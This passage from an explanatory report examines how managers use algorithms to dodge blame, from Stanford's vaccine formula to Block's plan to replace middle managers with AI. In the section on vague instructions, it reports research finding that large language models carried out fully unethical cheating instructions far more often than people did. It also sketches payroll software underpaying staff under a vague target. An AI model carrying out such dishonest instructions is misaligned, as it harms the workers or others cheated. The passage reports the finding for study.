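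But hospitals got early doses largely because their staff were caring for patients. An infected resident can infect patients and leave an intensive care unit short of doctors. A 68-year-old doctor who works from home has no better claim to an early dose than anyone else that age. Sharif Vakili, one of the protesting residents, told The Stanford Daily that a hospital administrator ran no greater risk than a supermarket cashier.

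Sehgal defended the formula by saying that other hospitals used similar variables and that any set of weights would put some group lower. This is true, but it means that people had to choose which group.

Stanford's leaders also failed to check the result against the number of doses. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that the formula put most residents and fellows among the first 10,000 people, but that leaders "did not recognize that essentially none would fall in the first wave", which had only 5,000 places. The check would have been easy. If the hospital had 20,000 eligible staff, even a lottery would have given 1,300 residents about 325 places, so a total of seven places for residents should have alarmed the leaders.

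Residents were the people most likely to notice the problem. Karen Hao, who reported on the formula for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that none of them took part in the decision and that staff had no way to give feedback afterwards.

### What a manager gains by blaming software

Suppose a shop employee asks why she works every Saturday night. A manager who answers "the system did it" instead of "I drew up the rota" denies having chosen and so avoids having to give a reason. The manager can also say that the system treats everyone the same, which makes the rota sound neutral, and that nobody in the shop can change it, which ends the argument. The employee can't easily reply because she doesn't know what the software took into account.

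Stanford's leaders blamed the algorithm at first, but by the evening they had apologised and taken "complete responsibility". One resident told NPR that people make algorithms and that people had reviewed the results several times. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley researcher who studies medical algorithms, told the San Francisco Chronicle that no one should hide behind an error in an algorithm "when they literally designed the algorithm".

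The residents were unusually well placed to reject the excuse that the algorithm was to blame. They had a council to speak for them, journalists were listening, and anyone could see that a doctor working from home needed less protection than one in intensive care. A packer on a temporary contract who gets an automatic warning has none of these advantages.

Sometimes a manager who blames the system is telling the truth. An Amazon area manager who says "I don't set the rate" is right, but one who says nothing can be done about 20 minutes of time off task is making a false excuse, because area managers can clear it. Blaming the system is an excuse if the manager could have changed the result or helped to set the rule behind it. Morrison may have had no part in designing Stanford's formula. If so, his words to the protesters were fair, though they would have been an excuse from whoever approved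 the formula. Executives who cite AI as the reason for job cuts, as at Block, still chose to make them.

When a supervisor has the right to override the software but no time to do so, "the system decided" is a fairly accurate description of what happened. But a more senior manager decided how many cases the supervisor had to check.

### Do people punish managers less when a machine fails?

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) used a laboratory experiment with 149 participants at a German university to test whether blaming a machine works. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. For 76 participants the delegate was another person, and for 73 it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as people did. The computer picked one answer at random, and a third person got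 extra money only if that answer was right.

That third person could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to four euros, and stated in advance what they would do in each case. The table shows the average change in pay.

| Whose answer counted | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Own, when the alternative was a person | +€2.03 | +€0.73 |
| Another person's | +€2.09 | +€0.83 |
| Own, when the alternative was an algorithm | +€2.38 | +€0.85 |
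| The algorithm's | +€2.70 | +€1.30 |

People who had relied on the algorithm did significantly better after a wrong answer than people who had made the mistake themselves (p = 0.041). Relying on another person made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because finding one significant effect and one non-significant effect doesn't show that the effects differ. The algorithm's advantage was about 35 cents larger than the human delegate's. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Participants also gave slightly more, though not significantly more, to people who had relied on the algorithm when its answer was right. They may simply have approved of using the algorithm.

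Even if the effect is real, participants in the experiment didn't take advantage of it. When they could delegate to an algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% when they could delegate to another person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. They also hadn't designed the algorithm, whereas Stanford's leaders were responsible for theirs.

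Other research is mixed. Feier and colleagues cite studies in which people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and in which people who monitored AI got less blame than people who worked without it. But in an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp, people felt about as responsible and guilty when they shared a decision with a machine as when they shared it with a person.

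### Do managers delegate dismissals to avoid blame?

If managers want to shift blame onto software, they should be more eager to use it for dismissals than for promotions. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested this online with 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany. Participants imagined being senior managers and predicted the future performance of ten software engineers. Some learned that their predictions would decide whom the company promoted, and others, whom it dismissed. All could use an algorithm's predictions instead of their own.

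Twenty-five per cent delegated dismissals, compared with about 21% who delegated promotions. The difference was not significant, but the results don't rule out a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with dismissals being delegated anywhere from five percentage points less often than promotions to 14 points more often.

Nobody lost a job in the experiment, and participants didn't have to explain a decision to an angry employee. They could win vouchers for accurate predictions but gained nothing by avoiding blame. The result is therefore weak evidence that real managers wouldn't blame software when telling someone they are losing their job.

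Testing the algorithm first had a larger effect. Only 15% of participants who had watched it make ten predictions delegated to it, compared with 30% of the others. The algorithm was on average slightly more accurate than the participants, so those who rejected it lost a little. But managers who have seen a system's mistakes find it harder to claim later that they had no reason to doubt it.

### Vague instructions and dishonest machines

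Software can also give managers cover before anything goes wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine precisely what to do.

Suppose a manager tells payroll software to cut overtime costs by 10%, and it removes the last ten minutes from everyone's recorded shift. The manager never asked it to underpay anyone. A payroll clerk given the same instruction might have asked how, and the manager would then have had to order the underpayment or drop the idea.

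The clerk might also have refused. Köbis and colleagues found that people giving instructions in ordinary language did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But machines, including large language models, were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often.

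These experiments measured cheating, not ordinary management, and a manager who sets a vague target may only be careless. The results still suggest that an employer should record the instructions managers give software as well as what the software does. In the payroll example, the record would show that nobody had told the software not to change the hours worked.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

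Blame can also move from a machine to the person closest to it. The researcher M. C. Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they could barely control, protecting the system and the company behind it. Feier and colleagues cite related work by Elish and Tim Hwang on aviation, where people continued to focus on human responsibility even as automation reduced human control.

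Anger can spread to people with even less responsibility. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there harassed passengers in other self-driving cars.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that well-meant rules can make this worse. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise that people must keep their discretion, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, while most research suggests they can't do so reliably. For instance, police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were.

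A policy that relies on oversight therefore lets an agency adopt a faulty system and hold its operators responsible for the results. One of Green's examples is a tool that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county defended it by stressing that supervisors had "full discretion" over these decisions. If the tool gives a dangerous case a low score and a supervisor accepts it, the county can say that the supervisor made the decision.

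Green is probably too pessimistic about human oversight in management generally. Car-parts merchants raised profits by changing forecasts, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which Allegheny staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But his argument about blame still applies wherever an employer makes someone responsible for a system without giving them the information or time to check it, as in the nominal review of Uber's account deactivations.

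Who gets blamed for a decision probably depends on who is explaining it and to whom. Suppose head office sets scheduling software to minimise labour costs, and the software gives an employee two shifts with only six hours between them. A shift lead clicks "approve". When the employee complains, the shift lead blames the software, but when a labour inspector asks, head office blames the shift lead for approving the schedule. Neither mentions the people who chose the setting.

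One reason Stanford's leaders blamed the algorithm may be that no junior employee had approved each place on the list. If 50 clerks had each confirmed 100 names, the leaders might have blamed the clerks for not noticing the missing residents.

The shift lead still has to face the employee. Maasland and Weißmüller cite experiments in which people blamed whoever carried out and delivered a decision instead of the person responsible for it. A supervisor who says "it's the system" may therefore be trying to avoid blame that belongs to someone else.

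### Names, reasons and the power to stop

One remedy is for the employer to name the people responsible for a decision. It should name whoever chose the software's objective and whoever approved its use. At Stanford, that would have meant naming the people who set the points for age and those who released the list. Supervisors should be held responsible only for what they could realistically check and change. Naming the shift lead who clicked "approve" would create a moral crumple zone, where the blame falls on someone who had little control over the decision.

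Specific written reasons would also have helped. A resident can learn almost nothing from "Your score was 1.6," but the first one to read "You received no points for your department because we have no department on record" would have spotted the problem immediately. A formula this simple could produce such explanations automatically for every employee.

Managers should also write down their reasons for the weights before they see the results. After a protest, anyone can find a respectable argument for the ranking they already have, and a language model can write one in seconds.

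Green proposes something similar for governments. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. A private employer has no public to consult, but a works council could play a similar role, as at LogisticsCorp.

This takes time, and a hospital can't spend months on consultation once it has a vaccine, but Stanford could have started earlier. UCSF, a hospital in nearby San Francisco, brought together doctors, administrators and ethics experts that autumn. They put everyone who worked in high-risk areas, including cleaners, in the same priority group, and at least one surgeon in training got an early appointment through a lottery. A lottery is neutral between the members of a group, and it is still clear that people decided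 who was in the group.

A trial run would have taken even less time. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed staff the tool and asked them to enter their job, age and level of training. The hospital would soon have seen that almost no residents qualified.

But a test helps only if someone acts on the result. If the chief residents were right about Tuesday, Stanford had three days to fix the list and didn't. Someone needed the authority to stop it and a duty to explain in writing if they didn't. Route Fifty reports that Mary Hawn, who chaired the surgery department, worked around the list by asking colleagues who were on it to bring a resident who saw patients and let the resident have the vaccine instead.

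Stanford soon abandoned the formula and asked department heads who was at highest risk. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a vaccine. This method could also be unfair, because department heads can have favourites, but a doctor left off the new list at least knew whom to ask.

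## Block's plan to do without middle managers, and the evidence on disappearing layers

In February 2026, Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, decided to cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. He said AI had made the cuts possible, but he openly took responsibility for the decision, unlike Stanford's leaders, who had blamed an algorithm for their own choice. A month later he published a plan for running the remaining company without a permanent layer of middle managers.

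In most of the workplaces described so far, software took over some of a supervisor's tasks without replacing the supervisor. Block's plan assumes that software can do most of a middle manager's job and that other staff can do the rest. The plan is too new to judge by its results, but researchers have studied how earlier software changed the number of managers and what happened on platforms that never had managers.

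### What Dorsey and Botha propose

Dorsey wrote the plan, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, with Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia and a member of Block's board. They argue that companies have layers of managers mainly to move information. Their first example is the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under a leader, ten tents formed a century, six centuries a cohort, and ten cohorts a legion of about 5,000. Each commander collected information from below and passed on decisions from above.

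On this account, hierarchy survives because one person can manage only three to eight others. (The limit can't be very strict, since a centurion had ten tent leaders under him.) Smaller teams require more layers, and more layers slow information down. Some companies tried to escape this trade-off, but Zappos lost many staff when it abolished management titles, and the games company Valve struggled to extend its flat structure beyond a few hundred people.

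Dorsey and Botha think AI can now move the information instead. Block's staff work remotely by default, so their decisions, plans, code and discussions leave written records. AI would use these records to maintain a "world model" of the company, a constantly updated picture of what people are building and what is holding them up. A second model would describe customers, using transactions from Cash App (Block's payment app) and Square (its system for shops).

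Software would then use both models to decide what to offer. If a restaurant is about to run short of cash before a quiet season, the software could put together a loan and offer it before the owner looks for one. No product manager would have planned that offer. If the software couldn't make the offer because Block lacked some capability, staff would learn from the failure what to build next.

Three roles would remain. Individual contributors build and run parts of the system. Directly responsible individuals take charge of a problem, such as shops leaving Square, for perhaps 90 days, and can draw on other teams to solve it. Player-coaches help colleagues develop but also write code or design products. People would still make ethical decisions and handle new situations and those in which a mistake could be disastrous. Dorsey and Botha expect parts of the plan to fail before they work.

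Their argument is most convincing for meetings in which managers tell each other what their teams are doing. But companies also use hierarchy to settle disagreements. Suppose two directly responsible individuals want the same five engineers for the next 90 days. The world model can show them the clash at once, but both have "full authority" to pull in resources, so someone else has to decide whose problem matters more, and the essay doesn't explain who. A senior executive who made that decision would be doing a middle manager's work.

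The world model also depends on what people write down. At Amazon's Polish warehouses, managers corrected bad forecasts and kept this from their superiors, so a model built from official records would not have included these corrections. Employees who know that AI reads all their messages may also write less candidly.

### What has happened at Block

Block was shrinking and reorganising before Dorsey made this argument. In July 2024 he abolished its separate business units and grouped staff by function, such as engineering or sales (Fortune, 2024). Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, citing Business Insider, reports a workforce of 13,000 in late 2023, about 1,000 job cuts in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025. In early February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of staff were at risk.

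On 26 February, Dorsey announced a much larger cut, which would leave fewer than 6,000 employees. He told staff in a message quoted in FOX6's *Block layoffs* that AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams" had changed how to run a company. Block's share price rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day, according to Kurtenbach (2026).

Figures are hard to find for how many of those who left were managers, or how many layers Block had before and after. The size of the cut doesn't show whether the company became flatter, because a company could go from 10,000 employees with 1,200 managers to 6,000 with 720 and managers would still be 12% of its staff.

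Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reports that within weeks Block had rehired about four of the 4,000 people it laid off, one of whom said Block's leaders had blamed the layoff on a clerical error. According to SightsIn Plus, Richard Hesse, a technical lead, was initially the only member of his team to keep his job. He spent days persuading leaders that he couldn't maintain critical customer systems alone, and the company rehired several of his colleagues. Hesse was passing information up the hierarchy, which is the job Dorsey and Botha want to give the world model. Either the model didn't yet contain that information or nobody consulted it.

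In July, Block released Buzz, a workspace that AI agents join as members alongside employees. Buzz logs every action under the agent's own identity, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). This should make it easier to trace an agent's mistake, though someone still has to notice it. Block's finance and operations chief, Amrita Ahuja, expects more companies to put agents on their organisation charts and to make workers responsible for training and deploying them, according to Rogelberg's *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (2026). Employees who manage no people would then do some supervising.

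Block's finances have held up well, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports wider profit margins in the second quarter. Dorsey said Block was shipping products faster and that other businesses could copy its approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). According to VectorShift's summary of the call, a JPMorgan analyst asked for proof that the reorganisation was working, and Dorsey cited shipping speed and the launch of Buzz.

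Block's gross profit in the third quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. Estrada (2026) reports 24% growth in the last quarter before the cut, so Block grew about as fast with far fewer people. That is an achievement, but it would also have happened if many of the 4,000 people cut had already been surplus. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes a 92% rise in adjusted operating income mostly to Cash App's lending, partly offset by rising loan losses, among other things. A lender can increase its profits quickly by lending more, but some of the losses come later.

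Wider margins are especially weak evidence that the plan is working. Dorsey and Botha write that a company with no deep understanding of its customers can use AI to cut staff and improve margins for a few quarters before a smarter rival absorbs it. By their account, a few good quarters can't show whether Block has that understanding.

On 4 November, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs, but did not disclose how many. The cuts were in customer operations, risk operations and the team that produces training and content. The message mentioned "better tools" for routine tasks and changes to reporting lines, but not AI specifically. In February, Dorsey had defended a single large cut by saying that repeated rounds are "destructive to morale".

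### How many managers a wider span removes

The number of people who report directly to one manager is that manager's span of control. With N workers and the same span, s, at every level, the lowest tier needs N/s managers, the next tier needs N/s², and so on up to one person at the top. The total is roughly:

managers = N/s + N/s² + N/s³ + … ≈ N/(s − 1)

The table applies this to 10,000 workers and rounds each layer up to a whole number of people. The last column gives managerial intensity, the share of all employees who are managers.

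| Span | Managers in each layer, from the bottom up | Layers | Total | Managerial intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,250, 157, 20, 3, 1 | 5 | 1,431 | 12.5% |
| 14 | 715, 52, 4, 1 | 4 | 772 | 7.2% |
| 50 | 200, 4, 1 | 3 | 205 | 2.0% |

Raising the span from 8 to 14 employees per manager removes only one layer but 659 managers, close to half of them. Raising it to 50 removes another 567. Meta's AI team already has 50 employees for each manager, according to Fortune (2026).

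Most of the managers who disappear are frontline supervisors. At a span of 8, they make up 1,250 of the 1,431 managers. If the company kept them all and removed everyone between them and the chief executive, it would save only 180 posts. Most of the savings in this calculation come from giving each frontline supervisor a larger team, although executives who promise to remove layers often talk about bureaucrats in the middle.

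### The work the sum leaves out

A manager's span depends on how much time each worker needs, but the formula treats it as a number the company can choose. A player-coach who spends half of a 40-hour week writing code has 20 hours left for the team. That allows two and a half hours a week for each person in a team of eight, about 86 minutes in a team of 14, and 24 minutes in a team of 50. In the team of 50, even a weekly half-hour conversation with each person would take more than the 20 hours.

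Those minutes have to cover a lot. Work Forward's newsletter article *Your player-coach is drowning* describes a player-coach with 15 direct reports. She inherited a poor performer who has been on an improvement plan for two quarters, three of her best people will leave unless they get better opportunities, and colleagues think one designer is no good. The case is only illustrative, but none of these problems is unusual.

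The number of conflicts can grow faster than the team. A team of eight contains 28 pairs of people who might fall out, a team of 14 contains 91, and a team of 50 contains 1,225. Most pairs never fall out, and in a large team many hardly work together, but a manager with six times as many people could easily face more than six times as many disputes.

The sum also leaves out hiring, sick leave, pay decisions, dismissals and the coaching that call-centre team leaders do. AI can help with some of this by drafting an appraisal or summarising a month's work. But an employee who thinks her pay is unfair needs to talk to someone who can change it. If that person manages 50 others, she may wait a long time or not ask.

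### Two ways software can replace managers

Software can reduce the number of managers either by helping each one supervise more people or by making workers need less supervision. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, a study in *Management Science*, builds on this distinction.

Suppose 1,000 workers each need two hours of supervision a week and each manager can provide 20 hours, so the company needs 100 managers. If a monitoring dashboard lets each manager do 25 hours' worth of supervision in the same time, the company needs only 80. It also needs 80 if a shared planning tool lets workers sort out more problems among themselves, so that each needs only 1.6 hours. The organisation chart looks the same in both cases, but workers make more decisions themselves with the planning tool, while with the dashboard they are supervised as closely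 as before.

A falling number of managers therefore doesn't show that workers have gained any freedom. Researchers have to check separately whether decisions have moved down to workers.

Block's world model could leave the company with few managers and a great deal of control at the top. An engineer who can use it to see what other teams are doing has less need to ask a manager. Dorsey could also use it to see what the engineer is doing, without relying on anyone in between. At LogisticsCorp, sensor data gave headquarters a detailed view of sites that local managers used to know best.

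### What collaboration tools did to 3,017 US firms

The Management Science study tested the distinction on software meant to reduce workers' need for supervision. Tools such as Jira and Smartsheet let colleagues plan tasks together and see each other's progress. The researchers tracked 3,017 listed US firms from 2010 to 2019 and counted a firm as an adopter from the first year its job adverts asked for experience with one of three such tools. They compared 622 adopters with 941 similar non-adopters, before and after adoption.

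Managerial intensity fell by 0.81 percentage points at adopters relative to the other firms, which is about 3% of the 25.2% average. In a firm of 10,000 people, that would mean about 81 fewer managers.

Job adverts for non-managers also contained about 5% more words associated with making one's own decisions and listed about 7% more social skills, such as teamwork and negotiation. This fits the idea that workers were managing themselves more. But adverts are only indirect evidence, since an employer can advertise for a "self-starter" and then check every decision that person makes.

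The study counted as managers only people in the top two of four seniority levels. This left out first-line supervisors, the people this reference is mostly about. When the researchers included the next level down, the fall was about twice as large, at 1.7 percentage points. The top two levels may also include senior specialists who supervise nobody, which could help explain why a quarter of employees counted as managers.

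Firms chose whether to adopt the tools, so something else might have caused both the adoption and the fall. To address this, the researchers also used adoption among a firm's peers to predict the firm's own adoption. This gave a fall of 6.2 points, more than seven times the main estimate, so the direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

Even the larger estimate falls far short of Block's plan to do without middle managers. The number of managers also grew, by about 2.8% a year across the whole sample. Their share of staff fell because the number of non-managers grew faster, by about 4.6% a year.

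Earlier research found that some technology strengthens hierarchy. As the study recounts, Guadalupe and Wulf (2010) found that firms that invested more in communication technology had more levels of management. Bloom and colleagues (2014) found that workers had less autonomy in companies with communication technology such as intranets, but more in companies with information technology such as planning and design software, where plant managers also had more people reporting to them.

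One explanation is that people do whatever has become easier. A machine operator with a problem will ask the boss if sending a message is easy, or fix the machine without asking if the answer is easy to look up. AI makes both easier, because it can explain a fault to the operator or summarise the operator's day for head office. Its effect will probably depend more on how companies set it up than on what it can do.

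### Generative AI and the skills firms ask for

*Skill Deprioritization* provides early evidence on generative AI by comparing job adverts from 1,820 listed US companies in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It compares companies whose work was more exposed to the technology with those whose work was less exposed, and sorts the skills in the adverts by the organising problem each helps to solve.

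| Organising problem | Change at more exposed companies |
|---|---|
| Dividing work into tasks | Fell by 23% |
| Coordinating people | Fell by 21.3% |
| Monitoring | Fell |
| Handling operational exceptions | Fell |
| Allocating tasks to people | No significant change |
| Designing incentives | No significant change |
| Resolving conflicts | No significant change |

These results support half of Dorsey and Botha's argument. Demand fell for coordination, which they think AI can take over, but did not clearly fall for incentives or conflict resolution, which their account of hierarchy mostly leaves out. In the example above, this would mean that companies seemed to want less help telling people about the clash over five engineers, but as much help as before settling it.

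The adverts show what companies expected, since few could have reorganised around ChatGPT within a year. The post-pandemic hiring boom was also ending during this period. If software and finance companies were more exposed to AI and also quicker to stop hiring, the comparison would overstate AI's part in the slump. But that wouldn't easily explain why demand fell for some managerial skills and not others. Models have also improved enormously since 2023, so skills for which demand held steady then may not be safe now.

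### Are layers disappearing elsewhere?

Several companies have announced similar changes. Fortune's April article reports that Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025, partly to "remove organizational layers". In May 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut 14% of its staff and replaced managers with player-coaches, according to Fortune. These announcements show what executives want to be seen doing, but they come from too few companies, all in technology, to establish what is happening to managers in general.

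Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reports that adverts for middle managers have fallen by 42% since April 2022. Adverts measure hiring, so the number of middle managers employed may have fallen by much less. For example, a company with 1,000 middle managers might lose 100 each year and normally advertise all 100 posts. If it advertised 42% fewer, it would replace 58 people and end the year with 958 managers, a fall of 4.2%.

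The starting date also exaggerates the change. April 2022 was during the hiring boom and seven months before ChatGPT was released, so a decline measured from then includes the end of the boom. Comparing the fall in adverts for managers with the fall in adverts for everyone else is more useful. For example, if the total number of adverts had fallen by 35%, managers' share would have dropped by only about 11%.

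The consulting firm Korn Ferry found that 41% of employees said their companies had reduced layers of management. The figure comes directly from employees, but it counts employees rather than layers. If a company with 50,000 staff removes one layer, all 50,000 can truthfully say yes. Employees may also not know about changes several levels above them. Korn Ferry sells advice on organising companies, so it has a financial interest in the subject.

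Official employment statistics are better in principle because they cover people in jobs across the whole economy. But the US occupational classification doesn't count first-line supervisors as managers, so a retailer could dismiss half of its shift leads without changing the official count. A company that renames its managers player-coaches might lower the count without changing much of what they do. The Management Science study also found that the number of managers can rise while their share of employment falls, so the total alone can mislead.

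In 2024 the research firm Gartner went further, forecasting that through 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and eliminate more than half of their middle-management positions. If those organisations were of average size, at least 10% of all middle-management jobs would have gone. Evidence of so large a cut is hard to find. The forecast looks much too high, although none of these measures rules it out completely, because none counts middle managers by the reason they lost their jobs.

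Companies were trying to cut managers long before generative AI. *The Ghost of Middle Management*, by Vertesi and Enriquez, describes how investors pressed American firms to do so in the 1990s. It also cites research by Adam Goldstein, who found that such restructuring went along with a larger managerial class. Companies that remove a layer of managers this year may later add one back under another name.

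### AI as the stated reason for job cuts

Many people doubted Dorsey's explanation of the February cut. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes the suspicion that companies use AI to make ordinary cost cutting look like progress. Dan Dolev, an analyst at Mizuho, said the vast majority of the cuts were probably not due to AI, and a former employee called the cuts organisational bloat "wearing an AI costume", as quoted in Futurism's *Block Bloat*. The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* also points to a history of overhiring and structural problems.

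Dorsey conceded part of this the day after the announcement, saying Block had overhired during the pandemic because he had wrongly built separate company structures for Square and Cash App. He added that Block had merged them in mid-2024 and that new businesses such as lending had since made its work more complex. Payment Expert (2026) reports that he aimed for more than $2 million of gross profit per employee, about four times the pre-pandemic level.

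Block should reach that target, but mainly by having fewer employees. It expects $12.63 billion of gross profit in 2026, which is about $2.1 million per person with 6,000 employees and about $1.26 million with 10,000. The ratio would be the same whether AI does the work of the other 4,000, the remaining staff work harder, or some of that work never needed doing.

Ahuja was more specific, telling Estrada that new tools, including Block's own AI system, goose, had given leaders confidence that smaller teams could handle "really meaningful bodies of work". That may well be true of programming, where AI has improved fastest, but it is less obviously true of recruiting or marketing. One critic quoted by Futurism complained that executives were treating AI as equally useful in every discipline.

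AI can also cause job cuts without doing anyone's work. Rogelberg reports that companies' investment in AI should exceed $730 billion in 2026. If a company spends an extra $100 million on AI and pays for it by cutting 500 jobs that cost $200,000 each, it can honestly say that AI led to the cuts, even though the remaining employees still have to do the work.

Executives have reasons to emphasise AI when they explain job cuts, whether or not it caused them. Citing AI lets them present the cuts as foresight rather than admit that they hired too many people. The rise in Block's share price doesn't prove that investors reward this explanation, because Block also expected to save $800 million to $900 million a year, and investors might have welcomed those savings however the company explained them.

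Even if Block's explanation is doubtful, AI may still affect jobs, and the fall in demand for coordination skills is at least some evidence that it does. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said in June 2026 that there was "zero evidence" of AI killing jobs, according to Fortune. That goes too far if it means that no company has cut jobs because of AI. Block probably had so many jobs to cut because it had overhired, and AI may be why Dorsey dared to cut so many at once.

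A company could make its claim easier to check by listing which tasks it has stopped, which AI now does and which it has given to the remaining staff. It could also publish the number of management layers and the average number of people reporting to each manager, before and after the cuts. Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). If they do, this information would help to distinguish companies that have reorganised around AI from those that have only become smaller.

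### Platforms that never had middle managers

Platforms such as Uber give a rough idea of what work without middle managers is like. Their software took over only the parts of a manager's job that are easy to calculate, such as matching drivers to trips, and left drivers to do the rest unpaid. Vertesi and Enriquez call this "automation by omission".

The researchers support this with 2019 interviews with 40 drivers for Uber, Lyft and Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery app. One driver had spent four or five hours every morning waiting for Amazon to release blocks of work, which it did at random times. Others tracked petrol, mileage and trips to decide when and where to drive, one of them in elaborate spreadsheets. Some paid outside services to schedule their work by grabbing blocks for them.

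This unpaid work can greatly reduce a driver's hourly earnings. A driver who spends four and a half hours securing a four-hour block that pays $20 an hour would earn $80 for eight and a half hours of work, or about $9.40 an hour, before paying for petrol.

Drivers also trained each other. They found the apps' advice vague or obvious and turned to online groups, where experienced drivers shared tips on pay, helped when a map failed during a delivery, and suggested how to answer an email ending someone's contract. At a company with managers, a new employee could have taken many of these problems to a supervisor, and a driver whose account Uber had closed could have gone to one too.

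Drivers lacked a manager's authority. Companies praise managers who depart from instructions when circumstances change, but the app may penalise a driver for doing the same.

Some of this work comes with self-employment. An independent taxi driver also has to decide when to work and whether a trip is worth the petrol, and people don't usually call that unpaid management. The argument is stronger where the platform creates the extra work, as when it releases blocks at random or gives instructions that don't fit the road. The interviews also predate several years of changes to the apps.

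Block's employees are in a much better position than these drivers. They earn salaries, and the plan gives them formal authority to make decisions. But they could still end up doing the work that managers used to do. If each of 6,000 employees spent two extra hours a week settling priorities, training colleagues and chasing information, that would total 12,000 hours, as much as 300 people working full time. With 14 people reporting to each manager, 6,000 workers would need only about 460 managers. Unless employees did the extra work in their evenings, Block would have saved much less than its organisation chart suggests.
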